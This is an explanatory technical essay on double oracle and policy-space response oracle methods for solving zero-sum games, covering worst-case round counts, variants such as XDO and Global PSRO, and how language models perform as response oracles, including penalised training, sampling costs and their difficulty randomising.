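McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double oracle method in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. In their main example, a robot chooses a route across a room, and an opponent chooses where to place hidden sensors to watch it. A route-finding algorithm can serve as the robot's best-response oracle, as in the example of the traveller and the inspector on the city grid.

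### Three rounds by hand

Suppose there are only four routes and four placements, with the following costs to the robot.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route 1** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Route 2** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Route 3** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Route 4** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Double oracle starts with an arbitrary action for each player, say route 1 and placement A. As in the opening example, it then repeatedly solves the small game made up of the actions found so far and adds each player's best response from the full game.

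| Round | Small game | Its equilibrium | New actions | Bounds on the full game's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 against A | 1 and A | 2 and B | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 1, 2 against A, B | 2 and B | 3 and C | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 against A, B, C | 3/8 on 2 and 5/8 on 3; half A, half C | none | 0.45 to 0.45 |

The best responses give bounds on the value of the full game. In round 2, the opponent can earn at most 0.7 against route 2, so the value is at most 0.7. The opponent earns at least 0.2 with placement B, so the value is at least 0.2. The gap between the bounds is the exploitability of the small game's equilibrium, so a solver can stop once the gap is small enough. Here the gap closes in round 3, and the method never needs route 4 or placement D.

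Double oracle always terminates at an equilibrium of the full game. It stops when neither oracle returns a new action, which means that each player already has a best response in the small game. Because the small game's solution is an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to that best response, so neither can gain in the full game. In every other round, at least one player gets a new action. If each player has N actions and starts with one, this can happen in at most 2N − 2 rounds, so the method stops within 2N − 1 rounds.

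McMahan and colleagues tested the double oracle method on a map of a university hall, divided into grids of up to 269 by 226 cells, with 16 to 328 possible sensor placements. It took 14 to 47 rounds. On the smallest problem it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 57 seconds for a linear program covering the whole game. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, although a shortage of memory explains part of that gap.

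### Training a policy for each response

In a video game or a long card game, a policy is a rule that chooses a move in every situation. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the double oracle idea to policies, which are usually neural networks. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and estimates the payoff table by playing the policies against each other. A procedure called a meta-strategy solver turns this table into a mixture over each population. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture, and the policy joins the population. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the policies.

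The choice of mixture determines which algorithm PSRO becomes. If the mixture always puts all its weight on the latest policy, each player responds only to the other's most recent one. If it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO is fictitious play, and if it is an equilibrium of the small game, PSRO is double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also tried solvers that keep some weight on every policy, because they were concerned that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents would do badly in situations those opponents never reach.

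The termination proof needs exact best responses, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. If a profitable response exists but training fails to find it, PSRO can stop at an equilibrium of the restricted game that isn't an equilibrium of the full game.

### Games that force it to add almost everything

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest bad case for double oracle, which must add all three actions because the only equilibrium uses all three. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, extend this to a game in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other wins by guessing it. An exact equilibrium again needs all 2^k strings, but an approximate one doesn't. After about 20 rounds, each player has the same ten strings, and with payoffs between 0 and 1 the exploitability has fallen to 0.1.

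Even an approximate equilibrium of their bigger-number game is hard to find. Both players name a number from 0 to N − 1, and the player with the higher number wins one point from the other, or two points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name N − 1.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which earns two points, while every higher number earns only one. In the small game with 0 and 1, both players name 1, and the best response to that is 2. The method keeps adding one number at a time until it has added them all.

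Random starting numbers don't help much. If M is the highest number in the opponent's strategy, M + 1 beats everything that a larger number would beat and earns an extra point against M. So the highest number in the small game rises by at most one per round. The higher of two random starting numbers averages about two-thirds of N, which leaves at least N/3 rounds on average. For 1,000-bit numbers, that is about 3.6 × 10^300 rounds. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exploitability stays at 0.5 or more until a player has the top number.

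This lower bound holds no matter how the method breaks ties. Zhang and Sandholm say that the best responses and the small games' equilibria are always unique. This is true if both players start with the same number. If the players start with 3 and 5, the third small game has several equilibria, but the argument above doesn't depend on which one the method picks.

Hazan and Koren's √N bound applies to every algorithm that uses only best responses and payoff look-ups, including double oracle. The bigger-number game, by contrast, is hard only for methods like double oracle, since anyone who reads its rules can name N − 1 immediately.

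The bigger-number game can be written compactly as a partially observable stochastic game, in which play moves from state to state and each player sees only part of the current state. The players choose their numbers one bit at a time, starting with the highest bit, without seeing each other's choices. The state only has to record the current bit position and which of five comparisons applies, such as "equal so far" or "the first player may be ahead by exactly one". The number of states is therefore proportional to k, while double oracle needs on the order of 2^k rounds.

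An extensive-form game is a tree with a separate branch for every possible history. The bigger-number game written this way has 4^k endings, so 2^k rounds are no longer exponential in the size of the description. For games with small trees, Zhang and Sandholm's lower bounds depend on adversarial tie-breaking.

In their zero-sum tree, chance picks one of k positions, and each player then plays 0 or 1. In the first position, player 2 wins if the choices differ. In the other positions, player 2 wins only if player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays 1. Player 1's starting plan is to always play 1, which can lose only in the first position. Player 2's best response is to play 0 there and anything elsewhere, so 2^(k−1) plans tie for best.

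An adversary can return these plans one at a time. Each time, player 1's oracle returns a copy of player 2's latest plan, which wins everywhere against that plan but loses somewhere against player 2's next one. The example fails if the method adds a response only when it raises the player's payoff, because player 2's new plans never raise player 2's payoff.

The table lists all five of Zhang and Sandholm's examples. In each, the number of rounds is exponential in k.

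| Game | Form | What an adversary must choose | Fewest actions per player in an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string (exact solution only) | stochastic, fully observable | nothing | about 2^k |
| Bigger number | stochastic, partially observable | nothing | 1 |
| Bigger number, without the extra point | stochastic, fully observable | best responses | 1 |
| Name one more than the opponent (not zero-sum) | tree, partially observable | starting plans and small-game equilibria | 1 |
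| The k positions | tree, fully observable | starting plans, small-game equilibria and best responses | 2 |

Without the extra point, every higher number is a best response, so the selection rule matters, as it does in the hill game. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on trees with fewer adversarial choices.

### Mixing at every decision

In sequential games, one cause of PSRO's slow progress is that a player using its mixture picks one policy at the start and follows it to the end. Extensive-form double oracle (XDO; McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by letting the player mix policies again at every information state, which is everything the player knows at that point in the game.

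For example, suppose player 1 chooses one of two games of rock-paper-scissors, and both players then play it. A plan for player 2 specifies an action for each game, so there are nine possible plans. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses from 150 random starts, and it added all nine plans in 122 of the runs. XDO needs only three, such as "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", because it can combine one plan's action in the first game with another plan's action in the second.

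Every round of XDO except the last adds a new action at some information state. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of information states, counting those where the game ends. The card game with 1,000 possible hands, for instance, has 2^1000 plans but only 2,000 pairs of a hand and an action. In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150, and it needed less than a twentieth as many rounds as PSRO to reach an exploitability of 0.1.

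Each round of XDO can take much more computation, though, because it requires solving a sequential game. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* that the total computation can grow exponentially with the number of small games. XDO halves its target error for each new small game, which roughly quadruples the computation, so after ten halvings a small game of the same size takes about a million times as much.

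Their alternative, AdaDO, adjusts how often it computes best responses, so the bound on total work grows only in proportion to the number of small games. They tested it on poker games and a sequential version of the resource-allocation game Blotto. In the best cases, its solutions were less than a tenth as exploitable as those of Linear CFR, a strong standard algorithm for poker.

None of this helps when both players submit a single 1,000-bit message at the same time, because each player then has only one decision, with 2^1000 actions, and XDO reduces to double oracle.

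### Choosing which response to add

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no meta-strategy solver that uses only the small game's payoffs can remove the worst case. For any such solver, starting policy and N, they construct a symmetric N-by-N game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies before reaching one.

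They fill in the payoff table by following the solver's choices. Each new policy is a best response to the solver's current mixture but not to any earlier mixture, and it beats every policy already in the table. The last policy therefore beats all the others and is an equilibrium by itself. They can also build such games with an equilibrium that uses any chosen odd number S of policies. A solver designed with knowledge of the full game would finish these games in at most S + 2 rounds. When S is 1, ordinary PSRO takes N − 1 rounds, although three would be enough.

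Global PSRO trains several candidate responses and compares them before adding one. It trains the candidates against K different mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the others random. For each candidate, it estimates the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population could achieve if that candidate were added. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opposing policy trained to make that estimate.

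With exact oracles, Zhang and colleagues prove that on certain games from their worst-case family, the expected number of policies added is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K − 1)).

Here c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads the oracle to a missing equilibrium policy. For S = 1 and K = 16, the formula gives 4.5 policies if c is 0.1, but about 133,000 if c is one in a million. So the remedy works well only if random mixtures have a reasonable chance of leading the oracle to such a policy. The theorem also doesn't cover games in general.

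The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The table shows the estimated exploitability of the best mixture in each population, averaged over the two players, after the same number of simulated steps. Each figure is a mean of four runs.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with small-game equilibria | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
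| Anytime PSRO, which responds to the population's least exploitable mixture | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, which rewards policies for being different (best version) | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, which stores the population in one network (best version) | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO started behind NeuPL but ended with about a third of NeuPL's exploitability. These figures rely on learned responses, so they may miss some weaknesses. In smaller games, which can be evaluated exactly, Global PSRO also did better in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, while ordinary PSRO was slightly better in Kuhn poker. Results worsened most when Zhang and colleagues removed the random mixtures or chose among the candidates at random, which suggests that the benefit comes from comparing varied candidates.

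### Training both responses on the same games

Joint-experience best response reduces the number of games simulated in each round, not the number of rounds. PSRO normally trains each player's response separately, and the games simulated for one player can't be reused to train another's response. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) simulate one set of games with all players following the current mixture, and train every response on it.

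A good response may use moves that the current mixture rarely makes, so the shared data contain little evidence about them. The simple version stayed close to PSRO in Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the data to cover, but stalled at a higher exploitability in Leduc poker. The most successful fix was to have players sometimes follow the response they were currently training, which produces more data about the moves it uses.

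With that fix, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with half as many training games. PSRO used 10,000 games per player in each of 100 rounds, or 2 million in total, while the shared version used 1 million. A version that trained the responses separately in every tenth round matched PSRO with 1.1 million games. The saving is at most a factor of two with two players, but it grows with the number of players. In three simulated environments with continuous movement, the shared version and PSRO had similar estimated exploitability.

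Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that if players explore with probability δ and their responses are within ε of the best, the final result is an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium, where R is the range of payoffs. But their best results came from δ = 0.5, where the bound is at least R and so guarantees nothing, leaving only experimental evidence for this setting.

### Why are a few strategies often enough?

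The most common explanation is that many games have equilibria with small support, meaning they use few actions. Double oracle adds at most one action per player in each round, so it can't find an exact equilibrium quickly if every equilibrium uses many actions.

Some evidence suggests that supports are often small. In one of McMahan and colleagues' robot problems, four of the opponent's 32 sensor placements received 99% of the weight. They attribute double oracle's advantage over a version that lists every placement to its tendency to find solutions with few actions. Lanctot and colleagues cite earlier work in which supports shrink in many games, depending on the length of the game and on how much hidden information players reveal. McAleer and colleagues suggest that sparse equilibria are common in large board games, video games and robotics, but they don't test this.

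Small support doesn't guarantee a quick search, however. The bigger-number game and some of Zhang and colleagues' constructions have equilibria with a single action per player, yet the search tries nearly every other action first. Large support also can't explain exponential running times when an approximate solution is enough, because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that every game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only a short list of actions. The running time depends on whether the best responses lead to the right actions early, and no known theorem establishes which realistic games have this property.

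Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play in very large games, and they cite successes in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game Stratego. But a strong player can still be far from equilibrium. Even in Leduc poker, where one can calculate exploitability exactly, PSRO remained clearly exploitable after 150 rounds.

Imperfect training may sometimes help. In the bigger-number game, a response that wins by more than one is worse than the best response, but it still wins. An oracle that chose at random among all winning numbers would skip most of the intermediate steps. Trained policies might benefit from this in real games too, but this is a guess.

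## What kind of oracle is a language model?

A language model comes closest to a smooth oracle when someone trains it on payoffs and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The number of rounds then depends on how likely the original model was to produce a good answer, not on how many answers exist, though the number of samples can still be enormous. A model that only reads the history in its prompt is more like a best-response oracle with unknown errors and an odd selection rule.

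### A training run or a prompt

A solver can use a language model to answer a query in two ways. It can train the model by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent mixture, as PSRO does with other neural networks, and then sample from the trained model. Or it can put the history of play into a prompt and use the model's reply as the answer.

| | Training run | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the query can contain | any opponent that one can sample from | a history that fits in the prompt |
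| What comes back | a distribution over answers | one answer |
| Cost of one query | many scored samples and weight updates | one pass over the history |
| Sources of randomness | the training samples and the final draw | the draw |

A training run can use another neural network or the uniform distribution over all texts as the opponent, though the explicit-list model allows neither as a query. In the hill game, where the higher string wins, an exact oracle queried with the uniform distribution would have to return the peak, but a training run plays against only a sample of opponents. If it samples 10,000, every string higher than all of them wins all 10,000 games, so the peak scores no better than any other such string.

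When the history is given to the model in a prompt, its length is the limit. A 1,000-bit message takes about 31 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), at four characters per token. The 138,629 messages that the smooth-oracle method needs to reach an exploitability of 0.1 take about 4.3 million tokens. The model also has to reread the history in every round, so the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of rounds, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* In this example, the total is about 300 billion tokens per player.

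### Penalised training is Hedge with a prior

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Let π₀(a) be the reference probability of action a, and let U(a) be the action's total payoff against everything the opponent has played. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σₐ π(a)U(a) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀).

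The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) when a is drawn from π. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

To find the best π, define

π*(a) = π₀(a)e^(ηU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π₀(a)e^(ηU(a)).

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

[ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)] / η.

Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*. So the optimum is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by the exponential of the scaled payoff. This is exactly Hedge if the reference policy is uniform, and Hedge with a prior otherwise.

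In the earlier example, three actions have total payoffs of 10, 9 and 5, and Hedge with η = 0.5 plays them with probabilities of about 59%, 36% and 5%. If the reference probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, the trained model should play them with probabilities of about 7%, 39% and 53%. As the totals grow, the payoffs gradually outweigh the reference probabilities. Once the totals have doubled to 20, 18 and 10, the model should play the actions with probabilities of about 20%, 67% and 12%.

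Hedge's regret proof needs only one change. The weights now add up to 1 at the start instead of N, and the action that turns out best starts with weight p, its reference probability. So ln(1/p) replaces ln N, and

regret ≤ √(T ln(1/p) / 2).

The average regret falls to ε after ln(1/p)/(2ε²) rounds. With p = 10^(−6) and ε = 0.1, that is 691 rounds, compared with 34,658 for a learner that starts from the uniform distribution over 1,000-bit messages. If both players train this way with the same p, they need 2,764 rounds to reduce the exploitability of their average strategies to 0.1.

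In this bound, a group of nearly best actions can take the place of the single best action. For example, a good argument has many wordings, each with a tiny probability. If all the wordings whose average payoff is within 0.01 of the best have a total reference probability of 10^(−6), the same 691 rounds give an average regret of at most 0.11.

Because U is a total, the coefficient on the penalty can stay fixed. A trainer who instead uses the average payoff against the opponent's past play has to reduce the coefficient as the game goes on, or the prior will never lose its influence. In the 691-round example, η is 0.4, so the coefficient is 2.5 for totals. For averages it has to be 2.5/t in round t, which falls from 2.5 in the first round to 0.0036 in the last.

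Training takes less compute if each round uses only the opponent's latest move and the latest model is the new reference. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by e^(η × latest payoff), and together the rounds produce the same π*.

### The samples cost up to 1/p

One way to sample from π* is rejection sampling, which draws an action a from the reference policy and keeps it with probability e^(η(U(a) − B)), where B is the highest total payoff of any action. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The expected number of draws is e^(ηB)/Z.

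Z is at least pe^(ηB), so this number is at most 1/p. It is also at most e^(ηt) after t rounds, because no total payoff exceeds t. With η = 0.4, the sampler needs at most 55 drafts after ten rounds. By round 35, e^(ηt) exceeds a million, and only the 1/p limit is still useful.

| Reference probability of the best action | Rounds for average regret 0.1 | Drafts per sample, late in the game |
|---|---|---|
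| 10^(−2) | 231 | up to 100 |
| 10^(−6) | 691 | up to 10^6 |
| 10^(−12) | 1,382 | up to 10^12 |
| 2^(−1000) | 34,658 | up to 10^301 |

Over all 691 rounds, the player may need about 660 million drafts. If a judge has to compare every draft with every past move of the opponent, it makes about 240 billion judgements. The player can save work by drawing a single pool of 4.6 million drafts and running ordinary Hedge on it. A pool of that size has a 99% chance of containing any particular action of probability 10^(−6). Against an opponent that adapts, though, the pool has to contain a good answer to every mixture the opponent might reach, which may take more drafts.

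In general, no method does much better than simple rejection sampling. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that can access a model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one response drawn from the model. In the strong version of the oracle, the algorithm may also choose the model's parameters. They measure the reference policy by its coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. If the optimal policy always gives one response, C is 1/p, where p is that response's probability under the reference policy.

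Their theorem concerns a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm must either ask for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or make a number of sampling calls of at least the order of

min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C),

where β is the strength of the penalty and d is the number of features that determine the rewards. The algorithm can search through parameter settings until it happens on one that favours the hidden response, which is exponential in d, or it can draw about C responses from the reference policy. The middle term is the counterpart of e^(ηt) in the rejection sampler, since β plays the part of 1/η.

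Foster and colleagues also note that sampling oracles and optimisation oracles are not equivalent in general. A best-response oracle finds the hidden response in one call, while a sampler that produces it with probability p needs about 1/p draws. In the hill game, sampling can be faster. If the reference policy outputs the peak with probability 10^(−6), then 4.6 million draws include the peak with 99% probability, and comparing the draws identifies it. The search would take exponentially long with an exact oracle and an unhelpful selection rule.

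An algorithm can need far fewer judgements than drafts. In Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm, the number of sampling calls grows with C, but the number of reward queries doesn't. The algorithm draws many pairs of responses and queries rewards only when a pair's features differ from those it has already covered. This suits a slow or expensive judge, but the method assumes that rewards are linear in the features, which is hard to confirm for a judge of free text.

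Feedback on unfinished answers can greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs to find a correct one. Suppose the reference model gives each of 30 correct tokens a probability of 63%. The whole sequence then has a probability of about one in a million, but if a judge confirmed each correct token in turn, the model would find the sequence in about 48 single-token tries on average. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove results of this kind for a simplified model in which each prompt has one correct response. With feedback only on complete responses, the number of reward queries grows as the inverse of the response's initial probability, and can be exponential in the response's length when the base model does no better than chance. With feedback after every token, the number of queries grows only linearly with length. In a game between two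 texts, this would require a judge who can predict how well an unfinished text will do.

### How likely is a good answer to begin with?

Sampling can estimate p when good answers are fairly common. The standard measure is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples succeeds. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines a coverage profile, which measures how much of the desired behaviour a model makes too unlikely, and finds that this profile predicts pass@K better than KL divergence does. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K at large K to test coverage in practice. It also cites a bound on Best-of-K, which draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model underweights at most half of the desired behaviour by a factor of N or more, 2N ln(1/ε) samples are enough to match the rest of that behaviour to within ε. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9,200 samples.

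These measurements require a way to recognise a good answer. If a million drafts contain nothing better than the current strategy, p may be 10^(−9), or no better strategy may exist. The missing-column game had the same problem.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied p directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce one particular line from a film and rewarded them only when the whole line appeared. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of p, but they also varied p within the same model. Training a model on the line beforehand made it easy to learn, and training against the line beforehand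 made learning fail.

The failures came from the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues report that a model can learn behaviour it had almost never shown if the reward measures partial progress, such as how many letters separate the output from the target. A judge's score in a game could help in the same way if slightly better texts earned slightly higher scores. The hill game allows partial progress, but the climb can take exponentially many steps.

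### Does training reach the optimum?

The formula for π* gives the target of penalised training, but ordinary training may end up far from it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that raises the probability of well-rewarded responses. They construct a one-prompt problem where the base model finds an optimal response in at most six tries on average, so Best-of-K solves it with a handful of samples. On the same problem, REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the highest reward.

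Huang and colleagues call the cause "coverage collapse." Early in training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best response falls to almost zero. The best response then hardly affects the updates, and progress stops for a very long time. This happens even with exact gradients, so more samples per step wouldn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent it either, because it has to be weak for the model to get within ε of the optimum.

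Resetting the reference to the latest model works better. If every step were exact, the error on a single prompt after t steps would be at most ln(1/p)/(ηt), and the best response would never become less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds when the steps are approximate, but their theorem requires extreme accuracy. With p = 10^(−6), η = 1 and a target error of 0.1, it takes 146 steps, each within a KL divergence of about 10^(−13) of its exact target. They show that variants of PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods, can meet this requirement when the model has fixed features and the rewards are linear in those features. The number of samples then grows in proportion to 1/p, as the sampling bounds suggest.

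Their reward function stays fixed, whereas in a game it changes whenever the opponent does. The exact updates still multiply out to Hedge with a prior, but the theorem about approximate updates doesn't cover an opponent that changes. Coverage collapse would do more harm in a game, because an action that does badly now may become the best response later. Under exact Hedge with η = 0.4, an action that scores 0 while its rivals score 1 in each of 20 rounds loses a factor of about 3,000 in relative weight, but it can regain that weight if it starts to do better. A trained model that has stopped producing the action gets no more evidence about it.

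Two copies of a model can also train against each other under a fixed penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. Suppose training finds the equilibrium of this penalised game. Neither player can then improve its penalised payoff by switching to another action. If the original model gives an action probability p, the penalty for always playing it is β ln(1/p), so switching to it gains at most β ln(1/p) in the original game. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and p = 10^(−6), keeping this bound below 0.1 requires β below about 0.007. This is a weak penalty of the kind that allowed coverage to collapse in Huang and colleagues' example. The bound is also weak for actions that the original model would almost never produce.

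The alternative, Hedge with resets, guarantees only that the *average* of all the models is hard to exploit. Playing that average requires keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each game.

Training a model on regret doesn't always test whether it can find an equilibrium. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) fine-tunes a model with a reward for each move, computed from the regrets of an existing poker solver. Because the solver has already done the search, the experiment tests how well a model can learn from equilibrium information, and it provides no evidence that the model could serve as the oracle.

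### Temperature is not payoff noise

The smooth oracle of Chen and colleagues adds noise to each action's total payoff. Language models also produce random output, but sampling alone doesn't make them smooth oracles, because temperature acts on the model's probabilities rather than on payoffs. Temperature flattens or sharpens these probabilities before the model draws the next token. At temperature τ, each option's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/τ.

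Suppose a model gives answer A 90% probability and answer B 10%, but B has earned 20 more points than A against the opponent's past play. Raising the temperature to 2 increases B's probability to 25%, and no temperature can bring it above 50%. Hedge, with the model's probabilities as its prior and η = 0.4, plays B 99.7% of the time.

The two kinds of randomness have the same mathematical form. Sampling at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and choosing the option with the highest total. After ideal penalised training, that logarithm is ln π₀(a) + ηU(a), plus a constant, so sampling from the model at temperature 1 is exactly the smooth-oracle call that Hedge with a prior requires. Without that training, the noise is added to log-probabilities that reflect the model's habits.

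Models that reason before answering are often barely random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and otherwise "0". In 100 separate calls, it answered "1" twice. As the requested probability of "1" rose, its answers switched from nearly always "0" to nearly always "1" at 50%, and raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. The seven other models they tested behaved the same way.

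Newer models still do this. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a version of matching pennies. The row player wants to match the column player and earns k times the basic prize if both choose the first action. In equilibrium, the row player chooses each action half the time whatever k is, because only the column player's prizes determine the row player's mix. At k = 8, the six models chose the first action in 95% to 99.7% of replies as the row player. People did much the same in the human experiment that Foster followed, where 96% chose the first action.

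In every reply that Foster read from two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model computed the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. At k = 2, the two actions are interchangeable, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one, and Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. A best-response oracle that does this breaks ties by list order, and nothing suggests that this rule would help a solver.

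Giving the models a random-number tool mostly fixed the execution. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, however, the models chose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where its own prizes favoured one action. Against four of the six models, an opponent that had studied a sample of their choices could still earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff.

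Showing the models their own past choices produced a different weakness. When told to mix equally, five of the six chose each option about half the time, but they did it by switching options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent who noticed this could predict most of their moves.

Better prompts can help a model randomise. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that kept a model's average score near zero in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to exploit patterns. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models can randomise, especially when the prompt states that uniform play is the equilibrium, while weaker ones play deterministically regardless of the prompt. In both cases the equilibrium is simple and well known. For a game of texts, a solver could leave the randomness to ordinary code. The model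 would propose candidates, and the code would score them and draw one with Hedge's probabilities. This would again take up to 1/p samples.

### How much regret do prompted models have?

Park and colleagues measured the regret of language models. In each round, the prompt listed the losses of every action in all earlier rounds, and the model replied with probabilities for its next choice. They didn't tell the model to minimise regret. In most of their tests with two actions, GPT-4's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was sometimes lower than that of the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm. The same was true when several models played each other in six well-known types of game and in 100 random games with three or four players.

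Even when total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, average regret can take a long time to fall. Over 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85 when the prompt gave only a summary of the history. The regret of follow the perturbed leader grew as T^0.52. If these rates continued, cutting the average regret to a tenth would take about 120 times as many rounds with follow the perturbed leader and 4.6 million times as many with GPT-4o.

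Park and colleagues also found simple sequences on which the average regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed no clear sign of falling. In one, an adversary looks at the model's probabilities and gives a loss of 10 to the more likely of two actions and 0 to the other. A player who always puts all the probability on one action loses 10 in every round, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 on average. Near-deterministic choices like those Foster observed would therefore lose close to 10 per round.

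In the other sequence, the better action alternates between the two each round, with some noise in the losses. Anyone who repeats the previous round's better action takes a loss of at least 9 out of 10 each time. GPT-4 did well when the same alternation had no noise, because it recognised the pattern. The successes are therefore harder to interpret, because some of the low regret came from predicting the next loss rather than from a strategy that is safe against any opponent.

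Park and colleagues offer a possible reason for the low regret. If the training data record people's choices, and people choose as if they added random noise to the total payoffs, a model that imitates them well would behave like the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm. Park and colleagues call this explanation hypothetical because it depends on assumptions about training data that the developers haven't published. They also trained small models directly to have low regret, and these models succeeded on the sequences where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends that approach to swap regret and still describes regret minimisation as unsolved for off-the-shelf models.

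These experiments are weak evidence about oracles because the prompt lists the payoff of every action. They test whether a model can choose well between two visible options, while the oracle in a game of texts has to find a good option among 2^1000 unlisted ones.

### Asking for a program

*Code-Space Response Oracles* does test the search, over 20 rounds of PSRO. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules of a game and the source code or descriptions of the opponents in the current mixture, then writes a program to play against them.

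Programs avoid several problems of prompting. A program can call a random-number generator, so it can easily play a mixed strategy. It can also react to thousands of situations without a new call to the model. An agent that consults a language model on every move needs 1,000 calls for one 1,000-throw match of rock-paper-scissors. The simplest refinement scheme in the experiments produces at most 220 programs in total, and these can play any number of matches.

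The experiments compared three ways of getting a program. The first uses the model's initial attempt. The second asks the model for up to ten revisions if the program loses to the current mixture. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variants and keeps modifying the ones that score well. The baseline is ordinary PSRO with neural networks. The table shows the average score per match against a set of test opponents and the largest average loss per match to any one of them.

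| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, average score | Rock-paper-scissors, heaviest loss | Leduc poker, heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 130 | 67 | 19.6 |
| Revisions after a loss | 99 | 32 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 | 58.4 |

In both games, more search produced a strategy that was harder to beat. The differences in Leduc poker are clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the gap between 32 and 25 in rock-paper-scissors is not, since the second figure varies by about 20.

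The heaviest loss is a lower bound on exploitability, and possibly a poor one. The test set had 43 hand-written bots for rock-paper-scissors but only three opponents for poker, one of which played an equilibrium strategy. None of them was trained to beat the new programs. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors at random has an exploitability of zero, but the best program here combined 32 methods of predicting its opponent. Trying to exploit opponents this way can make a player predictable, and an opponent with a copy of its code might do much better against it than any bot in the test.

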